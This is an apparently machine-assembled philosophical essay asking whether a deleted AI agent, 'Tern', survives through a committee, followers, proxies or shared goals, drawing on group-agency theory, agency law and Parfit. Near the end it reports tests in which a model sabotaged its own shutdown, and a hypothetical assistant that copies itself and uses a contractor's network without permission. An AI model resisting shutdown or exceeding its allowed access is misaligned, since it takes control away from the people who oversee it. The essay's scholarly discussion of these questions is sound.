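Under the premise-based rule the committee sues, and Tern is the only member who wanted it to. Tern settled both premises only because Lena and Karl disagreed about each of them. If Lena had accepted that the flooding was unlawful, that premise would have passed whatever Tern thought. Anyone in the third seat would have had the same influence that day, so the result doesn't show that the committee was Tern's instrument.

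With Tern's seat empty, neither premise gets more than one of the two votes it needs, so the committee cannot decide to sue, even though neither Lena nor Karl has changed their mind. If Mina then joins and votes no on both premises, both fail by 2 to 1 and the committee again does not sue. If she instead votes yes on both, it sues, as it did with Tern.

In each version the same committee continues without Tern, so its survival is no evidence that Tern has survived. It does not guarantee that Tern's goal will survive either. The committee could refuse to sue and still oppose the dam, for example by writing to the minister. But once it has found that the valley will stay dry and that the law favors the builder, it has lost two of its reasons for objecting. It might vote to drop the campaign and look after the valley's footpaths instead. The goal could also outlast the group, if Lena and Karl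 dissolved the committee and each kept fighting the dam alone.

Mina's votes might not decide the outcome if the committee had already recorded its findings while Tern was a member. A group that uses its past judgments as premises might treat both questions as closed and sue based on those findings, even though two of its three current members now reject each one. Tern's votes would then affect what the committee did after Tern's deletion, but only in the way that a law still affects people after the legislator who wrote it has died.

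The committee could also reopen the findings. Pettit allows groups to revise earlier commitments, but he thinks a group that did so whenever they became inconvenient would lose its credibility. How long Tern's votes matter would depend on how willing the committee's living members are to revisit them.

### How a group outlasts its members

List's examples of group agents include courts, universities, churches and states, all of which routinely replace the people in them. There are at least two ways to explain why such a group remains the same agent, and one appeals to its structure. Peter French, whose work Fourie summarises, argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision-making rules form an internal decision structure, which combines what individuals do into a corporate act. On a natural extension of this idea, the committee persists as long as people fill its seats and follow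 its rules, whoever they are.

The other explanation appeals to the commitments a group has made. Pettit points out that a person could know what someone called PP believes and not act on it if she didn't realise that she was PP. He thinks that, similarly, a group's past judgments will not guide its members unless they think of them as judgments that "we" made. So when Mina joins, she has to treat the committee's findings as those of a "we" that now includes her, even though she thinks they were mistaken. She can propose that the committee retract them. If she, Lena and Karl had started a new committee instead, it would have had nothing to retract.

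These explanations usually agree about whether a group has survived, but they can disagree. A committee might rewrite all its rules while keeping its commitments, or disown everything it had said while keeping its rules. Most people would probably say the committee had survived either change alone. If both happened at once and three new members joined, it might be unclear whether it was still the same committee.

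Neither explanation requires any particular member to remain. The committee could continue after Lena and Karl had left too, if others had joined in time. It could also give the seat to whatever system Dev manages to start from his files. It would not first have to decide whether that system was Tern, because it only needs rules about who may vote.

Even if Tern had founded the committee and written its rules, the committee would still be a different agent. List says that a group's founders may bear some responsibility for what it does, and he compares the designers of an AI system to the parents of an adult, who helped make her what she is but are separate people. Tern would have a similar relation to the committee, and its design would explain why the committee behaves as it does.

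### Human and artificial parts

List sees a close parallel between group agents and AI systems. Both are goal-directed agents that are not individual human beings, and both combine inputs from several sources and must revise their beliefs as new information arrives. He also suggests that a group agent can be viewed as a special case of an AI system, one that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. An agent could then have biological, electronic or social hardware, and he expects technology to blur the boundaries between them. The committee was already a mixture when it had one electronic and two human members.

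List holds that different materials can realise agency. This is a claim about agency in general, so it doesn't show that a particular agent such as Tern could move from its hardware to Lena and Karl and keep running. If Lena and Karl wrote down how Tern weighed evidence and followed that method exactly, they might become an agent of much the same kind as Tern, but it would still be an open question whether they had continued Tern or copied it.

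List also notes that people often help constitute group agents, which form out of human agents, but typically have only a causal relation to AI systems, which they design and put into operation. This difference matters more here than the parallel between the two cases. It means Lena can be part of the committee without being part of Tern, although she worked with both every week.

According to List, a 2019 article by Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argues that neither robots nor collective agents are morally responsible. If that is right, a mixed group presumably could not become responsible by combining the two, and Lena and Karl would be responsible for whatever the committee did. But this conclusion is only about responsibility, so someone could accept it and still think that a committee has beliefs and goals and acts on them.

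The enactive approach, which grounds agency in self-maintaining activity, gives another reason to treat the committee and Tern differently. It requires an agent to mark itself off as an individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms. *I Act Therefore I Live?* argues that groups and combinations of people with devices can meet all three conditions because their living components ensure that they do. Barandiaran and Almendros, two philosophers whom Fourie cites, apply the same conditions to current large language models and conclude that they are not agents. On this approach, the committee could have been an agent all along and Tern never one. The members sustained the committee by being alive, which deleting Tern did not change.

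*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) deals directly with agents made up of people and AI systems. It does not require the AI to be conscious or to share anyone's experience. Three things have to be in place instead:

- Goal alignment means that a common set of goals guides all the components. The AI does not have to understand human values, but it has to follow them reliably.
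- Functional complementarity means that people and the AI contribute different abilities and together achieve what neither could alone. A physician knows a patient's circumstances and an AI system finds patterns in thousands of scans.
- Stable interactivity means that the components keep adjusting to each other through lasting two-way feedback. A radiologist learns how much to trust the AI's confidence levels, and the AI improves with her corrections.

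The committee may have met these conditions while Tern belonged to it. All three members wanted to stop the dam, though they disagreed about suing. Tern kept track of deadlines and drafted objections, Lena and Karl knew people in the valley, and they met often enough to learn each other's strengths. When the operator deleted Tern, the feedback stopped in one direction, and the third condition immediately failed. If the committee had been a hybrid agent of this type, it stopped being one at the shutdown and continued as an ordinary human group.

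The account faces the objection of cognitive bloat, since Wikipedia also makes a real contribution to the work of a scholar who consults it while writing. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* replies that a component belongs to the agent only if it is indispensable to the way the whole system processes information and inseparable from it. This condition excludes Wikipedia, but it also means that Tern could not survive through the committee. If the committee could not do without Tern, the hybrid ended when Tern did. Otherwise, Tern was a tool the committee used rather than part of the agent.

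The requirement is probably too strict, since most committees can do without any one member, yet each member is still part of the committee. A weaker version might require only that the role be indispensable, not whoever fills it. Mina could then take over Tern's role without becoming Tern.

The other objection is that people and AI systems cannot understand each other. In the tradition of Hans-Georg Gadamer, understanding happens when people with different experiences of life meet and change each other's outlook. An algorithm has no experience of life, so on this view people can only use it as a tool. The reply is that acting together requires the parties to respond reliably to each other, and that even people who work well together need not share each other's experience. This seems right about the committee. Karl can count Lena's and Tern's votes without knowing what it is like to be Lena,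 or whether it is like anything to be Tern.

### When the AI was the whole procedure

The committee in the story had a procedure that did not depend on Tern. The outcome is less clear if Tern was the procedure. In that version, Lena and Karl never vote. They report what they have seen, Tern works out what it means and what to do about it, and they carry out its instructions. This arrangement may be more consistent than the voting committee because there are no conflicting majorities.

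Tern's beliefs and goals, together with two people's readiness to help, explain everything this group does, so by List's test there is no need to add the group as a second agent. Pettit counts a group as a further agent because its attitudes can diverge from those of its members, but this group's attitudes never diverge from Tern's. One could still describe the three as a group agent in which Tern does the thinking. The other two members' passivity does not rule this out, because Pettit accepts that most members of a group may never vote on anything, as long as they have some power to leave or object and choose not to use it.

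Tern might decide differently for the group than it would for itself. For example, the group's rules might limit it to lawful steps, while Tern on its own would have been willing to forge a survey. An observer would then have to know the group's commitments as well as Tern's to predict what Lena and Karl would do next. This would be some evidence of a separate group agent with Tern as its only officer.

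*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* would not count the arrangement as a hybrid agent in either case. It requires that the people can adjust the AI's behaviour and keep control over the goals of the whole, and Lena and Karl can do neither.

Now the operator deletes Tern. If Lena and Karl were only Tern's helpers, they are two people holding old instructions. If the three of them formed a group agent, that agent has lost its means of forming and revising beliefs. Karl may still go to Friday's hearing because Tern told him to on Monday. If the authority moves the hearing, he can change his own plans, but nobody can change the group's. The group is like the dead Otto rather than the sleeping one, because nothing left of it could revise its beliefs or plans later.

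Tern might have foreseen this and left instructions for every likely event. Lena and Karl could then seem to respond sensibly to news for months, as though something were still deciding. Pettit discusses a requirement that would exclude this case, which is that an agent's behaviour has to come from its own organisation and not from "remote control or advance rigging". He thinks groups that form their own judgments meet it easily. Two people following a dead system's list of contingencies do not, and they will have no guidance when something happens that isn't on the list.

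So the group is least able to continue without Tern in the variant where the followers depended on Tern most. The voting committee could continue because much of it never belonged to Tern.

Lena and Karl could meet the following week and agree to decide by vote from then on. If the old rules allowed this, the members had kept a power to change the group's decision procedure, so Tern was not quite the whole of that procedure. The group could then have survived the shutdown by using that power. Otherwise, Lena and Karl would be founding a new group.

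Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how any group becomes an agent. According to Pettit, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together, but it is hard to see how they could do this collectively unless they were already an agent. Pettit's earlier chapter suggests part of an answer. He points out that a group cannot vote on every procedure it follows, since each vote would need a procedure of its own. Its members must therefore follow some procedures simply because that is how they do things. Lena and Karl could each start to act on the results of their votes, for reasons of their own, and a group agent might emerge from the habit. No earlier agent, such as the old group or Tern, would have to start it.

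Pettit also rejects the idea that a group can take over its members' minds, which he compares to demonic possession. In his view, the individual always decides whether to act for the group or for herself, and in most cases she can leave. Even if Tern had made all of the group's decisions, Lena's willingness to carry them out would not mean that a second agent was living in her.

### Crowds without a procedure

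Most people who take up an AI system's goal will not belong to anything as organised as a committee. Tern might have convinced four thousand people in conversation, as it convinced Omar. They would share a goal, and perhaps the arguments for it.

List says this is not enough. When workers go on strike or villagers cooperate to provide something they all need, they may coordinate and even share intentions, but the agents are still the individual workers and villagers. The four thousand are less organised than that. Michael Bratman's account of shared intention would require each of them to intend that they act together and to know that the others intend it too. Pettit thinks even this would not be enough, because people can meet such conditions without having a way to keep their collective judgments consistent.

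A poll of the four thousand might find that most think the dam will flood the valley, most think the flooding is unlawful, and most oppose suing. The committee had to deal with the same pattern of opinion, but the crowd does not, because it has adopted none of these views and no one can hold it to them. Pettit makes this point about polls in which the public supports both lower taxes and higher spending of every kind. People can criticise a political party for holding that combination of views, but not a population whose members are each consistent. If the builder offered to lower the dam, the committee could accept or refuse, while the crowd could only produce four thousand separate reactions.

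Tern could have made the crowd look more unified by telling each person what to do and when. An observer might then have predicted the crowd's behaviour quite well by treating it as a single agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that anything people can usefully predict this way is an intentional system. List treats such success only as evidence that something has the states an agent needs. Here the evidence would be misleading, because the plans were in Tern and the people in the crowd knew only their own parts. After the shutdown they would still want to stop the dam, but each would have to work out alone what to do next, unless some of them met and agreed on a way to decide.

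## Shared plans, joint commitments and acting in an AI's name

People can also act together without a committee's rules and without forming an additional agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* begins with John Searle's example of people scattered about a park who all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. Searle then imagines dancers who make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and he thinks their intentions make the difference. A dancer runs because "we" are performing the piece, while each person in the park just wants to keep dry. Before the shutdown, Rosa and Tern may have been like two of the dancers. Omar, who makes his own plans, was more like someone in the park whom Tern had warned about the rain.

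Acting with an agent is different from being part of one. The same entry also describes a physics student whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. He is part of the country but doesn't care about the race. People who act together, however, each have some commitment to the shared activity. Rosa's commitment to stopping the dam is therefore at least as consistent with her being Tern's partner as with her being part of Tern.

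### Plans that mesh

Michael Bratman builds a shared intention out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert restates his 1993 version in *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009). Two people intend to do something together if and only if:

1. Each of them intends that they do it.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
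3. All this is common knowledge between them, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Subplans mesh if the two people could carry them all out. A couple who both intend to paint their house do not yet share an intention if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Even if their plans happen to fit, each must also be disposed to adjust if they stop fitting. Their reasons can differ, as when rival parties pass a law together. The later version in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* also requires the shared intention to lead to the joint act through each person's responses to what the other intends and does.

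Rosa as first described fits this account poorly. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, limits it to small-scale activity in which nobody has authority over anyone else, such as singing a duet but not playing in an orchestra with a conductor. Rosa asked Tern before every step. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, calls this kind of arrangement "human following AI instructions", in which the AI system controls what to do and the person controls how and whether to do it. A more independent Rosa would fit better. She might have wanted to write to the minister first when Tern proposed starting with the newspapers, and the two of them might have revised both plans until they meshed.

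Even then, Tern could share an intention only if it could have one. Yao denies that current AI systems form "we-intentions" or take part in genuine common knowledge. They adjust to feedback and break a user's goal into steps, which gives people what Yao calls a "functional illusion" of shared activity. But the only support Yao cites for the denial is a 2004 paper by Floridi and Sanders, which long predates systems like Tern. Yao wants to decide who should pay when such an interaction causes harm, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the shared activity is entirely an illusion.

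Anyone who makes this denial must also explain why Bratman's conditions are more than functional. An intention, in his theory, is a state that rules out some options, leads to further planning about means, and stays fairly stable over time. If Tern had states that played this role, calling the result an illusion would assume that real intentions need something more. Researchers are still investigating whether language models have such states. In *Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher discusses whether models contain representations that direct what they do, as an intention does, instead of only registering how things are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these models have the forms of agency people ascribe to them. A reader who shares that scepticism should conclude that Rosa never shared a plan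 with Tern and was acting alone with elaborate help.

Common knowledge also raises a practical difficulty. Tern would have had to keep track from day to day of what Rosa intended and what she knew about its plans. If it ran as several processes, one of them might have made an arrangement with her that the others had no information about. Its memory files could have supplied that information, provided every process read them.

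Even if Tern met all the conditions, the shared intention ended at the shutdown, because it consisted of both parties' intentions and Tern no longer had any. Rosa's half is also doubtful. David Velleman points out that a person can intend only what she thinks is up to her, and what two people do together is not up to either of them alone. Bratman replies that she can intend it if she can reasonably predict that the other will do his part, just as she can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if she can predict sun. Once Rosa hears about the deletion, she can no longer predict that Tern will do anything. She can still intend to stop the dam, but she can't intend that she and Tern stop it.

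Rosa may not feel any different after the shutdown. Searle thinks a person can have an intention of the form "we are doing this" even if nobody else is there. Someone who starts pushing a stalled car may think "we are pushing" when the other man is only leaning on it to stretch his calves. On this view, Rosa could sit down to write the day after the shutdown and sincerely think of the letter as something she and Tern were doing, exactly as she had the day before. Her sincerity would not be evidence that Tern was still doing its share.

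Keeping an intention she shared with Tern would not make Rosa Tern or keep Tern in existence, even on a rival approach that might seem to leave more of Tern behind. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, sets out a "plural subject" strategy on which a shared intention is a single mental state with two or more subjects, who share it as siblings share a parent. If Rosa and Tern had one intention between them, Rosa might still have the same intention now. In the same way, a woman who outlives her brother still has the mother they shared, but this does not make her the brother or keep him alive.

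### Commitments that nobody can cancel alone

Gilbert thinks that no set of personal intentions adds up to a shared one. In one of her examples, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, each privately decides to go only halfway. Before either tells the other, they meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go. Olive answers that they intend to go to the top. Gilbert considers this answer true, although neither hiker personally intends to go that far any more.

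Her alternative is that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". They become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, even without an explicit agreement. The intention belongs to the people together, even if they are not organised as a group agent.

Gilbert holds that one party to a joint commitment can't cancel it alone, unless they had some earlier understanding that either could drop out. Suppose Queenie and Rom are walking to the shops when Queenie announces that she is not going any further. Rom will naturally think that she can't just decide that. She can stop walking, but in Gilbert's view she needs his agreement to be released from their plan. Rom also has a standing to complain that a passer-by lacks, because Queenie owes it to him in particular to keep going.

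Tern could have produced the right words to enter such a commitment. If Rosa wrote "Shall we fight this together?" it could have answered "Yes", and later apologised for missing a deadline. It is less clear whether the answer would have expressed any readiness to commit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* takes up a proposal by Grindrod, who argues, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, that a model's words have meaning because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if he is right, this leaves open whether the model means anything by them, so Tern's "Yes" could have had the meaning of an acceptance without anyone having accepted.

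Even if Tern was not a moral agent, it might still have owed Rosa something on Gilbert's account, which allows for obligations that are not moral. Bratman had argued that a pillager and a lazy plunderer can raid a village together without the plunderer owing it to the pillager to search harder for loot, since nobody can have an obligation to do something so wrong. Gilbert replies that the plunderer does have this obligation, but that it is of a special, non-moral kind. However, Gilbert treats joint commitment as basic and does not explain it in other terms, and critics wonder whether it only redescribes the obligations it is meant to explain. Without an independent account of joint commitment, there is no clear test for whether a language model could be party to one.

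Strasser (2024) would resist classifying an AI system as either a partner or a tool, arguing that such systems increasingly occupy a middle ground for which philosophy has no established terms. That may well be true of Tern while it ran, but something that is only partly a partner can still cease to exist completely.

The shutdown raises a problem for Gilbert's account that it did not raise for Bratman's. Ned and Olive's plan survives although neither personally intends to carry it out, so Tern's commitment with Rosa does not end just because Tern no longer intends anything. And if Rosa needs Tern's agreement to be released, the rule, read literally, would bind her to the campaign for life, because Tern no longer exists to give it.

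It seems more reasonable to say that the commitment lapsed. Ned and Olive are both still on the hill, and each can still let the other down. After the shutdown, Rosa has no one to let down, and no one has standing to complain if she stops. Gilbert's rule covers one party's attempt to change or leave an existing commitment, not a party's destruction. The committee members' case could differ, since Lena and Karl may still be jointly committed to each other.

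Rosa might insist that she owes it to Tern to go on, as people feel bound by a promise to a dying friend. Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her* describes a continuing dispute about whether such obligations are possible, much of it about whether there is any subject to whom the living could owe them. Rosa can keep writing letters without settling that dispute. Even if such obligations are possible, that would show only that people can owe something to someone who is gone, not that Tern is still here.

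### Speaking for Tern

Rosa might claim only to act in Tern's name, which is more modest than claiming to be its partner. Ludwig published an account of proxy agency in 2014 and returned to the subject in *Proxy Agency* (2017). In proxy agency, what one person or group does counts, under the right conditions, as something that another has done. Both individuals and groups can have proxies. When a company's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the company files for bankruptcy, and when the US Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it.

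The account depends on the idea of a status function, which something can perform only because people collectively accept that it has that function. A banknote, for example, pays for bread only because people accept it as money. A spokesperson's role is also a status function, but unlike a banknote, she has to exercise her own agency to fill it. She chooses to speak, and often chooses the words, but the announcement counts as her employer's.

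Before the shutdown, Rosa was mostly a messenger. Forwarding Tern's letters did not make her its spokesperson, just as printing its leaflets for a fee would not have. She would have become its proxy if her own words had counted as Tern's. Tern could have asked her to speak for it, but the people she dealt with would also have had to accept her in that role. An editor who got a letter signed "Rosa, on behalf of Tern" would probably have taken it as the opinion of Rosa or of whoever ran the software. If the operator or the committee had appointed her as a spokesperson, she would have spoken for whichever of them appointed her, not for Tern.

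The committee is also where Rosa is most likely to have acted as Tern's proxy. Its members could have adopted a rule that let her cast Tern's vote when Tern was unavailable. Under that rule, she could attend the first meeting after the shutdown and vote yes on both premises, as Tern had. The committee would again decide to sue, and the minutes might record the deciding votes as Tern's.

So an act can count as Tern's after Tern is gone if the relevant people agree that it does. But their agreement can only create the role; it can't make Tern persist. People at a séance may accept a medium's words as a dead man's, and within their circle the words may have all the effects his own would have had, but he is still dead. Rosa would have cast the vote using her own judgment about what the rule required. That makes her a proxy, and a proxy is a separate agent from whoever she acts for.

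### When a principal dies

Courts have long had to decide what happens when someone acts for a person who has died. Lawyers call the person who acts the agent, using the word more narrowly than philosophers do, and the person she acts for the principal. An older American rule was strict. In the New York case *Weber v. Bridgman* (1889), Hartwig had held a power of attorney from Weber and dealt with Bridgman after Weber's death. The court held the act void, although Bridgman had not known that Weber was dead. Gross's *Revocation Of Broker's Authority Part 7* quotes a court's reasoning that "[t]here can be no agent where there is no principal."

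The modern rule is more lenient. An individual principal's death ends the proxy's actual authority only when the proxy has notice of it, according to section 3.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law. The institute's second Restatement had ended that authority even without notice, with some exceptions, according to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*. Actual authority depends on the proxy's reasonable belief, when she acts, that the principal wishes her to act. Apparent authority depends on what outsiders reasonably believe, so it can last longer. The Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice* has a similar rule for durable powers of attorney, which continue if the principal becomes incapacitated. If the holder acts in good faith without knowing of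 the death, the act generally binds the dead person's successors.

A proxy may therefore be able to bind the estate for a few days after the principal dies, but nobody takes this to mean that the principal was still alive. The rule protects people who acted without knowing of the death, and it shows that an act can count as a person's even after that person has ceased to exist. Authority can also end while the principal is still alive. The table compares the Restatement's rules with versions of the Tern case, as an analogy only.

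| What happens to the principal | What happens to the proxy's actual authority | Nearest version of the Tern case |
|---|---|---|
| A human principal dies | It ends once the proxy has notice | The operator stops every process and deletes the weights |
| A human principal loses capacity | It ends once the proxy has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has recognised it, unless a written document provides otherwise | The operator stops every process but keeps the weights |
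| A principal that is not an individual ceases to exist, or someone suspends its powers | It ends, except as other law provides | Either of the above |
| Circumstances change so that the proxy should conclude the principal would no longer agree | It ends | Tern keeps running with a new objective |

It also matters when the proxy acts. The court in *In Re Capuzzi Estate* held that a principal's death does not undo what the proxy had already completed. If Rosa had done everything needed to place an advertisement before the shutdown, its appearance a week later would not be a new exercise of authority. But she would be exercising authority anew in the letter she writes the following month, guessing at what Tern would have wanted.

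Some powers survive the death of the person who granted them. The Restatement's main example is a power given as security, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's property if the debt goes unpaid. This power can outlast the borrower because it exists to protect the lender or someone else, which is why the Restatement distinguishes it from ordinary authority. A lender who uses it is protecting his own interests and does not represent the dead borrower's.

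### Wills, foundations and the limits of the comparison

People who want to direct events after their death usually need someone else to hold the authority. An executor carries out a will, and a trustee owns and manages property for the trust's beneficiaries. A founder can also set up a corporation with its own money and board. Alfred Nobel died in 1896, and the foundation that manages his fortune still pays for prizes he described in his will. His wishes explain much of what the foundation does, but he did not award this year's prizes, and the foundation can employ people, sign contracts and make mistakes of its own.

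An executor may follow a dead woman's instructions to the letter, but the law still treats her as dead and the executor as a separate person. Rosa's loyalty to Tern's drafts likewise does not show that she and Tern are one agent, or that Tern survives through her.

The comparison fails in other respects. Current law does not treat an AI system as a principal. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and leaves it to other law to decide whether a person that is not an individual can be a principal. Tern therefore never gave Rosa legal authority that could lapse, and a court would look for a human being or a company behind each act. Yao cites a California statute, AB 316, that prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy alone as a defence. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Yao also discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing judicial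 opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The court found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. They could not treat the brief as someone else's act, and Rosa probably could not treat a defamatory letter that Tern had drafted as someone else's act either.

A deeper problem is that these rules assume it is already settled whether the principal has died. Weber's estate and Bridgman agreed that Weber had died but disagreed about what followed from his death. Whether Tern has died is itself disputed. The law has one rule for a principal who has died and another for one who might regain capacity, but to apply either, someone must first decide which principal Tern resembles, and that depends on what Tern was.

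Rosa and Omar could avoid the issue by setting up a foundation to oppose the dam. They could name it after Tern, copy Tern's arguments into the charter and require the board to consult its old drafts. The foundation would be a legal person with authority to act from the day it was formed. Because that authority would come from Rosa, Omar and the law of the place where they registered it, and not from Tern, deleting Tern would not reduce it.

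## Whether the same goals make the same agent

A foundation named after Tern would pursue Tern's goal, as Omar already does. Neither has Tern's weights or any authority from it, so only the shared goal could make either one a continuation of Tern. Many philosophers think that a person's mind, rather than her body, makes her the same person over time. They count goals among the mental links that matter, but only alongside others.

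### Memory, intention and character

John Locke tied personal identity to consciousness in a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. If a prince's consciousness, with its memories of the prince's life, entered a cobbler's body, Locke thought that person would be the prince, even if the neighbours took him for the cobbler. Joseph Butler replied in 1736 that memory can't create identity, because people can only remember what happened to themselves. Later philosophers avoided this circularity by using the concept of quasi-memories, which are apparent memories that derive in the right way from someone's past, whether or not it is the rememberer's own. We can therefore ask whether Dev's restarted system would have quasi-memories of Tern's campaign without first deciding whether it is Tern.

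Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) adds other links, such as carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief, a desire or a character trait. A person at one time and a person at another are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. They are psychologically continuous if a chain of strong connections joins them, so an old woman can be the same person as a girl whose life she has forgotten. The links also need the right kind of cause. A strict version of the theory accepts only the normal cause, which for human beings is a working brain. Looser versions accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all.

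| Link to Tern | Omar | Dev's files | A new model running the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | He remembers talking with Tern, not doing Tern's work | Records that nobody is using | It can use the records as quasi-memories |
| Intention | He shares the aim but makes his own plans | Plans that nobody is carrying out | It can carry out the plans Tern wrote down |
| Character | His own | Instructions describing Tern's manner | A mixture of those instructions and its own training |
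| Cause | Tern's arguments | Copying | Copying, and then another model's reading of the copy |

Omar shares a goal and some beliefs with Tern, but these are far fewer psychological connections than Parfit's threshold requires. A chain of connections cannot link them either, because every step in the chain must meet the threshold, and the step from Tern to Omar does not.

The case is harder to dismiss if someone talks with Tern for years and takes over most of its opinions, plans and habits of argument. If psychological connections can have any cause, she might be strongly connected to Tern. But she would still be connected to her earlier self, and she cannot be identical to both Tern and the woman who first met it. Parfit would describe this as something like a fusion of two people. Since her body, childhood memories and friendships come from her earlier self, most people would say that she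 is the same woman, much changed.

### One agent continuing as two

Suppose Dev loads his files on two models at once. Each system has the same links to Tern, but they are two systems, so they can't both be Tern. Parfit imagines surgeons who transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, after which two people wake up with his memories and character. Neither has a better claim to be him. Yet it seems strange to say the man has died, when he would have survived if just one transplant had worked.

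Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters in survival. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, summarise two more of his cases for this conclusion. In the Branch Line, a machine copies a man without destroying him. The copy isn't him, but he has as much reason for special concern about its future as about his own. In the Combined Spectrum, surgeons replace more and more of a person's body and mind with someone else's. Somewhere in the middle, the question of whether the original person is still there becomes empty, because no further fact would settle it. Dev might be in that position if half of his files turned out to be unreadable.

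The ban on branching works badly as a rule for shutdowns. If Tern stopped existing whenever two systems had an equal claim to be it, an operator could end Tern by starting a second copy. David Lewis proposed instead that two individuals were present all along and shared their earlier history. On this view both successors count as Tern, but the operator was already running two Terns before Dev did anything.

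### Counting agents by their goals

Arbel and colleagues count AI agents in order to decide where legal penalties should fall. They imagine a household assistant in 2030 that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's internet connection. The copies consult models from other companies, and one of the systems uses a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI calls, some of the models no longer exist.

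They distinguish two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification connects each AI action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals. They think both are necessary, because owners cannot supervise everything a capable system does, and a penalty deters a system only if it interferes with that system's goals.

Arbel and colleagues give the example of human twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna gives Betty no reason to stop, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's offences so that Betty can carry on. Arbel and colleagues say the law must treat this pair as one agent and punish both.

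In this case, the number of agents depends on goals rather than bodies, and the same test applies to software. Stanford University's *Can you be selfish without a self?* asks whether a programmer who calls one Claude model twice, with a different task each time, has created two agents. For Arbel and colleagues, the answer depends on what the two calls are trying to achieve. If one is trying to book a user's flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, they may be rivals, or both may be fairly satisfied with any booking.

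A goal test also suggests how an agent could survive a complete change of parts, like the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced one at a time. But the test can be hard to apply. Arbel and colleagues admit that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and that nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

They therefore propose a legal structure that would make the clusters of goals form by themselves. Humans would own an "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, and AI systems would run it. Only a system holding its secure digital key could spend its money or sign its contracts. That system would have good reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since any other system could waste the money. A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt. This is a prediction from economic reasoning, and although the three authors have built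 a simulation in which language models respond to changing incentives, it does not test whether A-corps would become coherent agents.

On this approach, an agent is shut down, from its own point of view, only if whatever has the goals is stopped. Copied weights in a folder are "like DNA in a test tube" until someone runs them as an agent. If an A-corp is the agent, dissolving it is a shutdown even if every weight survives, but switching off one of the systems that run it is not. If Tern had shared control of an A-corp with another system that wanted to stop the dam, that agent would have continued after the operator deleted Tern.

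### Whether the count can include people

Arbel and colleagues think psychological features are a sensible way to distinguish agents, "whether AI, human, or otherwise". Their example uses human twins, who in one version count as one agent. Their test can therefore be tried on Omar, though they designed it for AI systems.

While Tern ran, Omar and Tern would each have been satisfied if the other had stopped the dam. The twins who share everything are satisfied in this way about all their goals, but Omar and Tern shared only one. Omar also wants to keep his savings and stay out of court. A fine would give him a reason to change his behaviour whatever happened to Tern, so a legislator who wanted to influence both would have to treat them separately.

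The result might differ for a follower who cared only about the dam, gave Tern her money and took the blame for its mistakes. Even then, the law would not have to treat her and Tern as one agent to deter both, since conspirators can be liable for one another's crimes and still be different people.

Suppose, though, that the devoted follower and Tern did form one agent. When the operator deletes Tern, the follower goes on working for the same goal, so by a goal test that agent may still exist. But Tern would have been only one member of it, as it was of the committee, so Tern would not survive just because the agent did.

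### Goals that refer to their owner

An indexical goal is met only if the agent itself achieves it. Arbel and colleagues give the example of wanting to climb Mount Kilimanjaro, which a friend's climb would not satisfy. An AI system trained to be helpful might likewise want to be the one that helps the user, not just want the user to be helped.

If Tern's goal was for anyone to stop the dam, Omar could achieve it after Tern's deletion, much as an executor can carry out a dead woman's wishes. If the goal was for Tern to stop the dam, Omar's success would not count. Omar could not take over that second goal, because when he thinks "I will stop the dam", he is thinking about himself. Similarly, two runners who both think "I will win" have different goals, and only one of them can succeed.

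Indexical goals make it harder to count agents by their goals. To know whether Dev's restarted system has Tern's old goal, we have to know whether "I" refers to the same agent in both cases, which is the question the goal was supposed to help answer. One way to avoid this circularity is to look at behaviour. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a system with an indexical goal would avoid sharing control with exact copies of itself, because each copy would want the money for its own efforts. A system that did share control would be treating the copies' success as its own.

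Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine", instead of "yourself", be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the warning may only have made the shutdown sound more drastic, and none of the tests gave a model the chance to continue through a person.

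### Pupils and converts

Sharing a goal is not enough for identity. A pupil who takes up her teacher's life's work does not become her teacher, nor does a convert become the missionary. The teacher and the pupil can disagree, and either can die while the other lives. A goal-based account of identity therefore needs a further condition that rules out such cases.

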